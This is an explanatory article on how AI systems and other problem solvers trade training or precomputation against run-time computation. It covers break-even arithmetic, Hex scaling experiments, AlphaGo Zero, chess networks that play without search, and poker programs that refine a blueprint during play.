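# Trading computation at run time against training, caching and precomputed results

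## Computation spent before and after a question arrives

A system that answers questions, whether a person, a chess program or a language model, can compute before or after a question arrives. For example, a child who knows only addition works out 7 × 8 by adding up eight sevens when asked. A classmate who knows the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 recalls 56, because she spent some weeks beforehand learning all eighty-one products, including some she may never be asked for. When asked for 47 × 86, she combines the two methods by recalling four products from the table, then shifting and adding them.

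Deliberation, in the broad sense, is any computation done to choose an answer or an action, whether before or after a question arrives. Precomputation is the part done before. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) describes the usual approach in computer science, in which an off-line phase may take a long time because a system goes through it only once, and answers are quick afterwards. Database indexes have worked this way for decades.

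### Where finished work is stored

The results of computation done before a question arrives must be stored until they are needed. A neural network stores them in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. The network uses its weights to compute an answer rather than look one up, so it can answer questions that never came up in training, though the answer may be wrong. A lookup table stores the answer to each question it covers, so answering only requires finding the entry. Its answers can be exact, but it cannot answer a question it does not contain.

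A cache stores results as the system runs. The system does the full computation the first time someone asks a question, and returns the stored result when anyone asks it again. A system can also leave notes in its environment, such as a student's crib sheet or a file that a program writes to disk and reads again a week later. Notes make it harder to measure how much deliberation a system has stored, because an inspector who looks only at the student's memory or the model's weights will miss them.

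### Training compute and inference compute

In machine learning, the standard names for computation at the two stages are training compute and inference compute, also called test-time compute. Training compute is all the arithmetic done in a training run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one question or choose one action.

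A language model performs one inference, or pass through the network, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) give the rule of thumb that one inference takes about the square root of the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. They estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that one inference takes 3 × 10¹¹, so training took as much computation as a trillion inferences.

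Running a widely used model for a year can take more computation than training it. Villalobos and Atkinson consider a case in which 300 million people each send a model one 1,000-token query a day. In a year the model makes about 110 trillion passes, one for each token. Training a model of GPT-3's size, on the amount of data that makes the best use of the training computation, would take about a tenth as much computation as those passes.

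Amortization means doing a computation once and spreading the work over many later uses. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Pierre Marquis gave this as the reason for translating a body of knowledge into a form that allows fast answers. The aim is to "push as much of the computational overhead into the off-line phase". According to Epoch AI, the research institute that published Villalobos and Atkinson's report, AI developers now amortize computation on a large scale, commonly training a leading model on tens of thousands of processors when each running copy needs only a few dozen.

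Several techniques move computation between training and run time while keeping performance constant. Distillation trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a larger or slower one, which adds computation during training and reduces the computation needed for each answer. Search and chain of thought reduce the training needed but add computation to each answer. Search generates and compares many candidate moves or answers before choosing one. In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

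### The equal-performance curve

If a system can make up for less training with more computation at run time, the combinations of the two that reach a given standard form an equal-performance curve. With training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the curve falls from left to right.

AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind program for solving programming-contest problems, generated many candidate programs for each problem, filtered them and submitted a few. Using its published results with ten submissions allowed, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a model with a tenth of the training compute could do as well if it used about thirty times the inference compute. This trade has a limit, because the filter does not always pick the best candidates. At some point extra candidates no longer help, and no number of them can make up for a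 further cut in training. Inference compute also has a minimum, since the program must generate at least one candidate.

Between wall and floor, the slope gives the exchange rate: how much inference compute must be added to make up for a given cut in training compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI writes it as an exponent. Let f(T, I) be the output of a model on which a developer has spent T in training and I in running it. Then

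f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · xʳ),

so that a developer who divides the training compute by x must multiply the running compute by xʳ to stay level. Epoch AI puts r at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. The AlphaCode estimate corresponds to about 1.5, and in the board game Hex ten times the training replaces about fifteen times the search. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) works with the simplest case, r = 1, in which doubling the training compute and halving the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. This is a convenience. Villalobos and Atkinson found that, over the whole length of a curve, a tenfold saving on either side usually costs somewhat more than tenfold on the other.

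Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 10²⁶ FLOP to run it. Even with r = 1 in the formula, doubling either amount doubles the output, and doubling both quadruples it because twice as many copies are at work and each is twice as efficient.

These trades have limits. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a single technique typically saves about one order of magnitude of computation in either training or inference, and that a combination of techniques saves two or three. They made a large exception for tasks in which a computer can check every attempt with little computation, such as code that must pass automatic tests. For these tasks, they thought six orders of magnitude of extra inference might replace three of training. They reached this estimate by extrapolating their fitted formula over twice the range of the data, and said they had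 low confidence in it.

### The break-even rule

An exchange rate describes what is technically possible. Whether preparation is worth its cost is a matter of counting questions. Let preparation cost P. Let a question cost t without preparation and c with it. After n questions the unprepared system has spent n·t and the prepared one P + n·c. The two totals are equal when

n = P / (t − c),

and from that number on, preparation is the cheaper course.

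Suppose the child needs ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to learn her table, and that a product takes ten seconds by repeated addition and one second from memory. Each recalled product saves nine seconds, so she recovers the learning time after 36,000 / 9 = 4,000 products, or 200 days at twenty a day. If recall took nine seconds, she would need 36,000 products, and if it took ten, she would never recover the time.

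In practice, the break-even point ranges from a handful of questions to hundreds of billions. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) reports timings for software that condenses the results of a database query. Precomputation did not save time for a single run, but it had by the end of the third, and after six runs the version without it had taken about twice as long. At the high end, Villalobos and Atkinson cite a comparison of two families of language models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Cerebras-GPT needs less training compute to reach a given quality, and it uses less compute in total up to about 200 billion inferences, after which Pythia uses less.

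*H-BRICK* (Özaslan and Özaslan, 2026) shows what affects the number of questions needed before computing in advance saves work overall. The questions are whether a robot can get from one cell to another on a grid map with one-way passages, which a planner for warehouse robots might use. A program can search the map afresh for each question, or it can first build an index that records, for each block of the map, which border cells lead to which others. Across eight maps and six patterns of one-way traffic, the index made up for the computation spent building it after between 46 and 57,581 questions, in the cases where it did so at all.

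Most of that spread came from t. A typical search took 1,820 microseconds in the traffic pattern where nearly every cell could reach every other. It took 17.6 microseconds where traffic followed a single general direction, because a search ends quickly when it can reach only a few cells. The typical time to build the index fell much less, from 0.28 to 0.15 seconds. On one map, a maze of narrow corridors, searching was so quick that using the index took longer under five of the six patterns, so building it would not have saved time for any number of questions.

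Özaslan and Özaslan's measurements also suggest that longer preparation does not always make answers faster, and that what a system computes in advance can matter more than how long it spends computing it. When they enlarged the blocks from 24 cells a side to 64, their index took 11 to 14 times as long to build, but the time per question hardly changed. Another index, O'Reach, took less time to build and used less memory, yet on average it was 2,240 times as fast as plain searching, compared with 190 times for theirs.

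### One question against every question

Computation at run time can all go into the one question that has arrived, while preparation has to cover every question that might come. The break-even rule does not account for this advantage.

*A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) draws this contrast for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act. In decision-time planning, the program simulates what could follow from its current situation, picks one action, and starts over in the next situation. In background planning, the program uses simulations to improve a stored estimate of how good each action is in every situation, and when it has to act, it only consults that estimate.

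Much of the background work can go to waste. In one standard teaching problem, a program learns to steer a car around a bend as fast as possible. The car can get into 9,115 combinations of position and speed, but a driver who always makes the best choice can only ever reach about 600 of them. A method that works through all the combinations in turn spends most of its effort on situations that such a driver will never see.

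Errors in stored results also last longer. Alver and Precup expected a program with neural networks to do worse if it updated its stored estimate from simulations while its model of the world was still poor, because the damage to the estimate could be permanent. A program that plans at decision time uses a bad simulation for one choice, then discards it. Their experiments, which they call illustrative, suggested that in modern versions with neural networks, decision-time planning did as well as updating a stored estimate, or better. In the simplest versions, which used tables instead of networks, the two approaches performed equally well.

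How well preparation can stand in for thinking on the spot therefore depends on how predictable the questions are, as well as on how many will come. A small change to the break-even rule captures this. Suppose that only a fraction h of the questions have a stored answer. For the rest, the system looks in vain, at cost c, and then does the full computation, at cost t. The average cost per question is c + (1 − h)t, the saving is ht − c, and preparation pays after

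n = P / (ht − c)

questions. If all the products put to the child come from her table, she breaks even after 4,000, as before. If half of them do, she needs 9,000, and if a fifth do, 36,000. At a tenth the saving is zero.

She could learn a bigger table, but then storage capacity matters. A multiplication table for factors up to 9 has 81 entries, one for factors up to 99 has 9,801, and one for factors up to 999 has nearly a million. This kind of growth is normal. *Conditional Indexing Lower Bounds and Normalization Boundaries for Elastic Subsequence Matching* (2026) treats a search problem in which every question is a string of d binary digits. A table with an answer for each of the 2ᵈ possible strings allows direct lookup, but it has about a million entries for twenty digits and about a trillion for forty.

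The robot maps present the same difficulty. For the largest map, a full table of which cells can reach which others would take about 240 times as much storage as Özaslan and Özaslan's index. Their index and the child's method for 47 × 86 are both compromises that store the pieces many questions share and compute the rest when a question arrives.

### Limits on one stage

A single-stage limit caps the computation in one stage and leaves the other stages unlimited. A chess clock, for example, limits what a player can work out during the game but not the years of study before it. Similarly, a teacher who allows two seconds for each product rules out counting up in sevens but barely affects a child who knows the multiplication table.

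A law that forbade training runs above a set number of FLOP would cap the computation spent before a question arrives. By 2023, policy proposals included a moratorium on training runs above a certain size and compulsory licences to train large models. Villalobos and Atkinson warned that such policies should account for extra inference compute, which a company could use to get better capabilities out of a model for itself or for a few customers.

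The AlphaCode estimate implies that a developer capped at a tenth of the training compute would need about thirty times as much compute for each answer. That may be acceptable for a laboratory with a thousand important questions, but probably not for a service with 300 million daily users. A cap on thinking time shifts work into preparation, where it helps only with questions that somebody foresaw and had room to store. The effect of either cap depends on how far the unrestricted stage can make up for the restricted one before more compute there stops helping.

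## Hex: ten times the training for fifteen times less search

Board games suit the study of equal-performance curves, because programs can play each other thousands of times and the results place them all on one scale of strength. Early game programs did most of their computing during play. IBM's Deep Blue, for instance, evaluated over a hundred million chess positions a second with hand-written rules, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2017, computes heavily both in training and during play, and a developer can raise or lower either amount. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied both amounts for Hex and measured how much more of one made up for less of the other.

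### Hex and the Elo scale

Two players play Hex on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each owns a pair of opposite edges. They take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the first to join their two edges with an unbroken chain of stones wins. Stones never move, no game can end in a draw, and the player who goes first always wins if they make no mistakes. The board can be any size. On a 9×9 board, a game lasts at most 81 moves.

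The Elo system, best known from chess, turns match results into ratings. A player rated a can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

points per game against a player rated b, with one point for a win. Equal ratings predict half the points, and a lead of 500 predicts about 95%. Only differences between ratings matter, so whoever uses the scale has to choose a zero. Jones put it at perfect play, which makes the rating of every imperfect program negative. A program at −500 should win about one game in nineteen against a perfect opponent.

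### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes how the parts fit together in a small version for chess. The network takes a position and outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game.

The search then builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step the program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, which becomes a new node, and the program uses the value to update the average result of every move on the path. At each fork it follows the move a with the highest

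Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of playing a in position s, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move. The constant c is 1.5 in Braun's program. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits add up.

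Suppose the search has visited a position 16 times. It has tried the move with the highest probability, 0.6, twelve times, with an average result of 0.1 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). It has tried another move, with a probability of 0.1, once, with a result of 0.3. The formula gives 0.1 + 0.28 = 0.38 for the first move and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for the second, so the search tries the second next. If that move keeps getting good results, it will overtake the network's first choice.

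When the search has used up its budget, the program chooses a move using the share of visits each move received, which serves as an improved policy. The program plays both sides until the game ends, so it needs no human games to learn from. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the visit shares and its value closer to the final result. In the next games, the network's better first guesses lead the search to better moves, and the cycle repeats.

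Training an AlphaZero program therefore consists mostly of search, whose results the network stores in its weights. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran the network about 2,000 times in self-play for each time they ran it backwards to adjust the weights. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) trains programs without search and adds search only for play. Training one Othello program this way took 1.8 hours. For the games it covers, the paper estimates that training with search would have taken from about 100 days to many years on the same hardware, if the programs had needed as many games.

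The number of nodes determines how much computation a search takes, because the network runs once for each node. In the smallest possible search, which has one node, the network evaluates only the current position, and the program chooses its move from that evaluation alone.

### What Jones measured

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. All the networks used a 64-node search during training. Below perfect play, strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a program with ten times its opponent's training should win about 95% of their games, and one with twice the training about 70%. Larger boards needed more compute for the same strength, in a pattern regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from results on smaller ones.

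To measure the exchange, he varied only the search that the 9×9 programs used in play, from 1 node to 512. Many combinations of training and search reached the same Elo. Ten times the training made up for about fifteen times less compute in play, down to the minimum of one node. This makes the exponent r in Epoch AI's formula about 1.2. If the rate held over the whole range and the network stayed the same size, going from 512 nodes to one would take about 200 times the training.

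Jones was surprised that training and search could be exchanged so easily, because he had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than during training. He explained the result by the usual advantage of computing at run time, which is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to cover all of them.

For a program trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP whose network uses 4.1 million FLOP per node, ten times the search, or 640 nodes instead of 64, adds about 2.4 billion FLOP to a move. Ten times the training adds 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, nearly four million times as much, but has a similar effect on strength for that one move.

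AlphaZero's design probably helped as well. Its network learns to predict the outcome of a 64-node search, so it learns in training what a search would otherwise have to work out during play. A system trained differently might not trade training for search so smoothly.

### Epoch AI's replication

Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended the experiment with Jones's code and data. They found that strength followed an S-curve in training compute and another in the number of search nodes. Each curve starts nearly flat, climbs, and flattens again. They fitted the formula

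Elo = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M),

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, E is a constant and each σ is an S-curve.

The contributions of training and search add up, so a developer can cut one and keep the same strength by adding enough of the other to regain the lost points. The exchange rate between them is the ratio of the two curves' slopes. It is steady where both curves climb steadily, as Jones found. Once the search curve has flattened, searching more nodes gains too few points to make up for a cut in training.

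Villalobos and Atkinson measured how far training and search could be traded for each other at different levels of playing strength. They counted only the part of each equal-performance curve where the marginal rate was better than six to one. The table gives their results as multiples, with Jones's overall rate for comparison.

| Strength of play | Increase in training | Search it replaces |
|---|---|---|
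| Low (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10 times | about 40 times |
| Overall rate on 9×9 (Jones) | 10 times | about 15 times |
| High (Villalobos and Atkinson) | about 40 times | about 13 times |
| Near perfect (Villalobos and Atkinson) | no exchange | no exchange |

For weak programs, then, extra training is an efficient way to reduce search. For strong ones, training must increase by a larger factor than search falls. Villalobos and Atkinson attribute the change to a ceiling on what the network can do alone. Larger networks with more training did not reach perfect play without search, and beyond about −500 Elo a program needed more search nodes to improve. Close to perfect play, a single combination of training and search minimised both kinds of compute, and neither could replace the other.

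A cap on search would therefore have done little to hold these programs back at a modest level of play, provided their developers could train them more. But no amount of training would have brought them to perfect play under the cap.

The replication was not fully independent, since it relied on Jones's code and data, and the fit used only networks whose size and training grew together in one particular way. The S-curves also come from a very flexible family of formulas. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), who proposed the family for machine learning in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve in one variable. A good fit is therefore little evidence of why the exchange stops. There is less doubt that it stops near perfect play, because no program can rate higher than a perfect one.

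Developers can also shift compute between training and run time in Hex by training a smaller network for longer, which reduces the compute needed for each node of the search. When Villalobos and Atkinson combined this with changes in the number of nodes, the range of the tradeoff was nearly the sum of the two separate ranges. They considered this a special case, because techniques that work in similar ways usually interfere with each other.

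### When the extra training pays

The break-even rule shows when a developer should make the exchange. Suppose a 9×9 program has had 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and searches 64 nodes a move. At Jones's rate, raising the training to 10¹⁶ FLOP allows the developer to cut the search to about 4 nodes without losing strength. At 4.1 million FLOP a node, the cost of a move falls from 262 million FLOP to about 17 million. The extra training costs 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the developer breaks even after

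9 × 10¹⁵ / 245 million ≈ 37 million moves.

A player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so this is at least 900,000 games.

The figures are only an illustration, because network size varies with training compute and changes the compute needed per node. Jones estimated that a network with two layers of 512 neurons each uses about 500,000 FLOP per evaluation. Starting from that network, the developer would need about 300 million moves to break even. Search also cannot shrink below one node. If the better-trained network took more than about four times as much compute to run as the original, even a one-node search would exceed the 17 million FLOP, and the developer could not get the full saving.

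For AlphaZero programs, the break-even point is easier to estimate by counting moves. If nearly all the training compute goes into self-play, as it did for Neumann and Gros, then 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP is enough for about 34 million training moves at 64 nodes each. The compute saved on search equals the compute spent on extra training when the program has made about 7% more moves in use than it made in that training. This holds for a network of any size, as long as the size stays the same, because the compute per node cancels out.

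Over a few thousand tournament games, the reduced search would therefore save less computation than the extra training uses. But if a rule allowed only four nodes a move, a developer would need the extra training to keep the same strength, even for a single game.

### Other board games

Jones measured this exchange rate in one game, Hex, on small boards and with small networks. Hex has simple rules, no dice and no hidden information. Later work with AlphaZero and similar programs covers other games, but most of it varied either training or search, not both, so it can test only parts of his result.

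Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They compared 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs, and found that playing strength rose as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games. They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex data. A tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 220 Elo points in their games and about 520 in Hex (400 times the exponent). They did not know why the gain was larger in Hex, but suggested that the games themselves or the shape of the networks might explain it.

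They could not derive an exchange rate between training and search from these results, because every program searched 300 nodes per move in both training and play. If search helped as much in Connect Four as in Hex, the lower return on training would mean that extra training replaced less search in Connect Four, but their main experiment did not test whether search helped equally in both games.

In a side experiment, Neumann and Gros did vary search, by giving fully trained Connect Four programs equal compute for each move, so that programs with smaller networks could search more nodes. Larger networks played better up to a certain size, although the smallest ones searched up to a hundred times as many nodes. The trend broke at a larger size when the programs had more compute per move. The experiment shows how to divide a fixed amount of run-time compute between a larger network and a deeper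 search, but not how much training could replace either, since all the programs had as much training as they could use.

A time limit during play may also affect how developers spend their training compute. Neumann and Gros estimated that, if their scaling law applied to Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have trained stronger programs in the same training time by using networks up to a hundred times larger. They added that smaller networks run faster, which can be critical when time per move is limited.

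More training compute does not always produce a stronger network. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained programs on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and found that strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same late positions keep coming up. In Oware, the larger networks got better at these easy endings and worse at the more important openings. Neumann and Gros again fixed the search at 300 steps, so they did not test whether a deeper search could have made up for the loss. In such a game, enlarging the network to save search could increase the amount of search needed.

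Braun measured the effect of search in chess over a much wider range. The program gained about 470 Elo when the search went from 100 to 1,000 nodes, about 190 from 1,000 to 10,000, and about 140 from 10,000 to 100,000. Braun ran more of the search in parallel at the larger sizes, which may have reduced the gains somewhat. Even so, the pattern resembles the upper part of Epoch AI's S-curve, where each further tenfold increase in search replaces less training.

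Braun also trained a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters to imitate the full one. With 100,000 nodes it reached 2,873 Elo, close to the 2,925 that the full network reached with 1,000, so it needed about a hundred times as many nodes for similar strength. If compute per node is proportional to the number of parameters, the small network used seven or eight times as much compute per move, though Braun found that the number of parameters was a poor guide to actual speed. This comparison concerns network size and imitation, so it does not show how much run-time compute additional training can replace.

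*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared programs trained by two methods on 9×9 Go, using searches of 0 to 800 simulations (search steps) per move. Programs from both methods played better with more search, so the benefit of search during play is not limited to Hex or to one training method. Because the comparison was between training methods, it does not show how much ten times the training would have helped.

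Even in Hex, search may not close a large gap in playing strength. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested a network on a 13×13 board with searches of 100 to 1,600 simulations. With search, the network won 91% to 99% of games against the same network without search. It won none against KataHex, a strong Hex program, at any of these search sizes. These results come from a single training run.

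The same experiment shows that a small search can make play worse. When a symbolic rule for judging positions replaced the network, a program that ran 100 simulations won only 11.5% of its games against the rule alone. It needed 800 simulations to win more than half, and at 1,600 it won them all. In Jones's programs, whose networks had learned from search, more training could make up for less search all the way down to one node. A program that gets its first guesses from a different source may need to search hundreds of nodes before search helps at all.

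All of Jones's programs also played the game they had trained on. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) tested AlphaZero on a variant of a game that it had not trained on. The researchers trained it for up to two weeks on one variant of a tic-tac-toe-like game, then had it play a second. The first player can always win either variant. Moving first against minimax, a standard search method that needs no training, AlphaZero won all 100 games in the variant it had trained on and lost all 100 in the other. The results were the same whether AlphaZero used no search, 100 simulations or 1,000.

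## Go, chess and poker: how far training can replace search

Jones could increase training and search in small steps because his Hex programs were small. Most published comparisons for Go, chess and poker test a program only with its full search and with none. They measure how much strength the program loses without search, but seldom how much extra training would restore it.

### Go: AlphaGo Zero without its search

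AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned from games against itself in the same kind of training loop as AlphaZero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the strongest version for 40 days on 29 million of these games, then ran a tournament against earlier programs with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo on a machine with four TPUs, Google's neural-network chips. Its raw network, which did no search and played the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055.

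Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program, so by the Elo formula it should score about one point in 210,000 games between them. The network alone was also nearly 700 points below AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play was probably due to the search.

The raw network, which played without lookahead, was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 while searching on 176 graphics processors. At that gap, the 2017 network would be expected to win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because DeepMind had also improved its methods between the two programs. An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none, using 4 TPUs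 against AlphaGo Lee's 48. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, but training time alone does not show which program used more computation for training.

Part of the 2,130-point gap comes from searching more than the network did in training. In the three-day run, its training games used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations. The rest of the gap comes from search results that were available in training but that the network had not learned. These may include the results of reading ladders, long forced sequences in which one player chases a group of stones across the board and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase succeeds. Human beginners learn early to read ladders move by move, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

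If training replaced search in Go at Jones's rate for Hex, replacing 20,000 simulations with one would take about 4,500 times as much training, or about 500 years on the hardware that DeepMind used for 40 days. Go might need less training than that, or much more. The tournament rated the raw network only at the end of its training, and one rating with search and one without are not enough to determine the rate.

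### Chess: training a network on Stockfish's answers

In chess, researchers have tried to replace search by training a network directly on its results. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million positions. Stockfish searched each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion estimates.

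The largest network was a transformer, the design behind language models, with 270 million parameters. It takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest prediction, without examining the opponent's replies.

The chess model reached a rating of 2,895 against human players in Lichess blitz (fast) games, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by looking up positions from its training data, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not there. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions were in that data.

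Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the ratings of humans and programs may not be comparable, humans tend to resign lost games that a program would play on, and programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than humans do.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate in the training data as a 100% chance of winning, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network scored all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, so the program did use some search in won positions. The network also received only the current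 position, not the earlier moves, so it could not foresee a draw by repetition.

The table compares programs with and without search. The Go and chess ratings come from separate tournaments, so only the rating gains from search can be compared across the two games. Even that comparison is rough, because AlphaGo Zero's search was perhaps fifty times as large as the 400 simulations that AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero used here. Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. For both AlphaZero and Leela, the rating without search is that of the network's policy, which needs one run of the network per move.

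| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, against Stockfish at 50 ms a move | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |

The network was 412 points behind the engine used to train it, so it should score about 8% against that engine. Larger networks came closer, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that to 270 million added 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a still larger network would close the gap or a different design would be needed.

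Better networks can replace much of an older program's search. Leela's value network judges the position after each legal move, so it runs about 30 times per turn. It reached a rating of 2,418 without any further search, while AlphaZero needed 400 simulations to reach 2,470. The training behind that Leela network was unpublished at the time, so the comparison doesn't show how much training was needed to save that search.

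### What the chess network cost in advance

Stockfish's work on the training data should be counted as computation done before the game. It took about 8,864 days, or 24 years, on a single processor thread. At 50 milliseconds per legal move, Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds for a typical position, so in the same time it could have chosen about 510 million moves in actual games. Even if training and running the network took no computation, the network would have to play that many moves before it saved any Stockfish time.

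Stockfish also relies on earlier computation. Its search evaluates positions with a small neural network designed to run very fast, which its developers trained on the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. The transformer therefore learned from a search that already used a trained network.

The program still needs a lot of computation without search. The network processes a 79-token input for each of about 30 legal moves, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so choosing a move takes roughly 1.3 trillion FLOP. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical and expected them to do badly in computer tournaments that limit computation. A limit on FLOP or seconds per move could stop the program from playing at all, even though a ban on looking ahead would barely affect it.

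*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, adapts the transformer to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting models beat theirs at a similar size with fewer operations. One of the models recognised a fortress, a position in which the weaker side cannot win but can hold out indefinitely. It judged the position correctly and found the only move that draws, whereas top chess engines that rely on search miss such ideas. Fortresses are hard for these engines because searching a fixed number of moves ahead cannot prove that the stronger side will never make progress. In such positions, training can supply a judgement that more search would be slow to reach.

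*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to train another network that plays without search, and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, a 15-layer Leela network, and describes it as grandmaster level when it runs only once per move. The paper's match is weak support for that description, because BT4 won all five games against a single human rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster level. BT4 also learned from self-play with tree search, so its training used a great deal of search even though it plays without any.

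In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz and colleagues trained a language model to keep track of the board and make good legal moves, then added search in two forms. In external search, a separate procedure explores possible continuations with the model's help. In internal search, the model writes out its exploration as text before it chooses a move, much like a chain of thought.

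### Poker: a blueprint refined during play

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards, which appear over four rounds of betting. The two-player game without betting limits has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). No computer could store a separate decision for each, so programmers shrink the game first. They allow only a few bet sizes and sort similar hands into groups, called buckets. The program treats all hands in a bucket as identical.

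The program then solves the smaller game by playing against itself. After each practice hand, it calculates how much better every other action would have done and raises the probability of those that would have done better. The result is a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. Many earlier poker programs simply looked up their moves in such a blueprint. Brown (2026) recalls in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that the annual computer poker competition became a contest of scaling up models.

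Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player poker in January 2017. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), it played the first two betting rounds from its blueprint. In the last two, it re-solved the rest of the hand in finer detail, taking into account any unusual bet its opponent had made. A third component extended the blueprint to cover bets that opponents had tried.

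Brown and Sandholm's later program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 and relied on search for more of the game. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that Pluribus normally used the blueprint alone only in the first round. From the second round on, it searched for a better strategy for the hand in progress.

This kind of search needs the blueprint even when it replaces the blueprint's moves. A chess program can stop looking ahead at some position and estimate its value. In poker, the value of a position depends on what the opponents believe about the player's cards, and therefore on how the player would have acted with other hands. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and calculates as if its opponent chose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then have an expected value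 of zero, so the program may play rock every time, and a real opponent will switch to paper.

Pluribus guards against this by assuming that each player can choose among four strategies for play beyond the point where its search stops. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A lopsided strategy then scores badly in the search, because one of the four would exploit it. The blueprint still has to play well by itself in the first round, but in later rounds the search needs it only as a rough guide to what comes next, so it can be coarser there.

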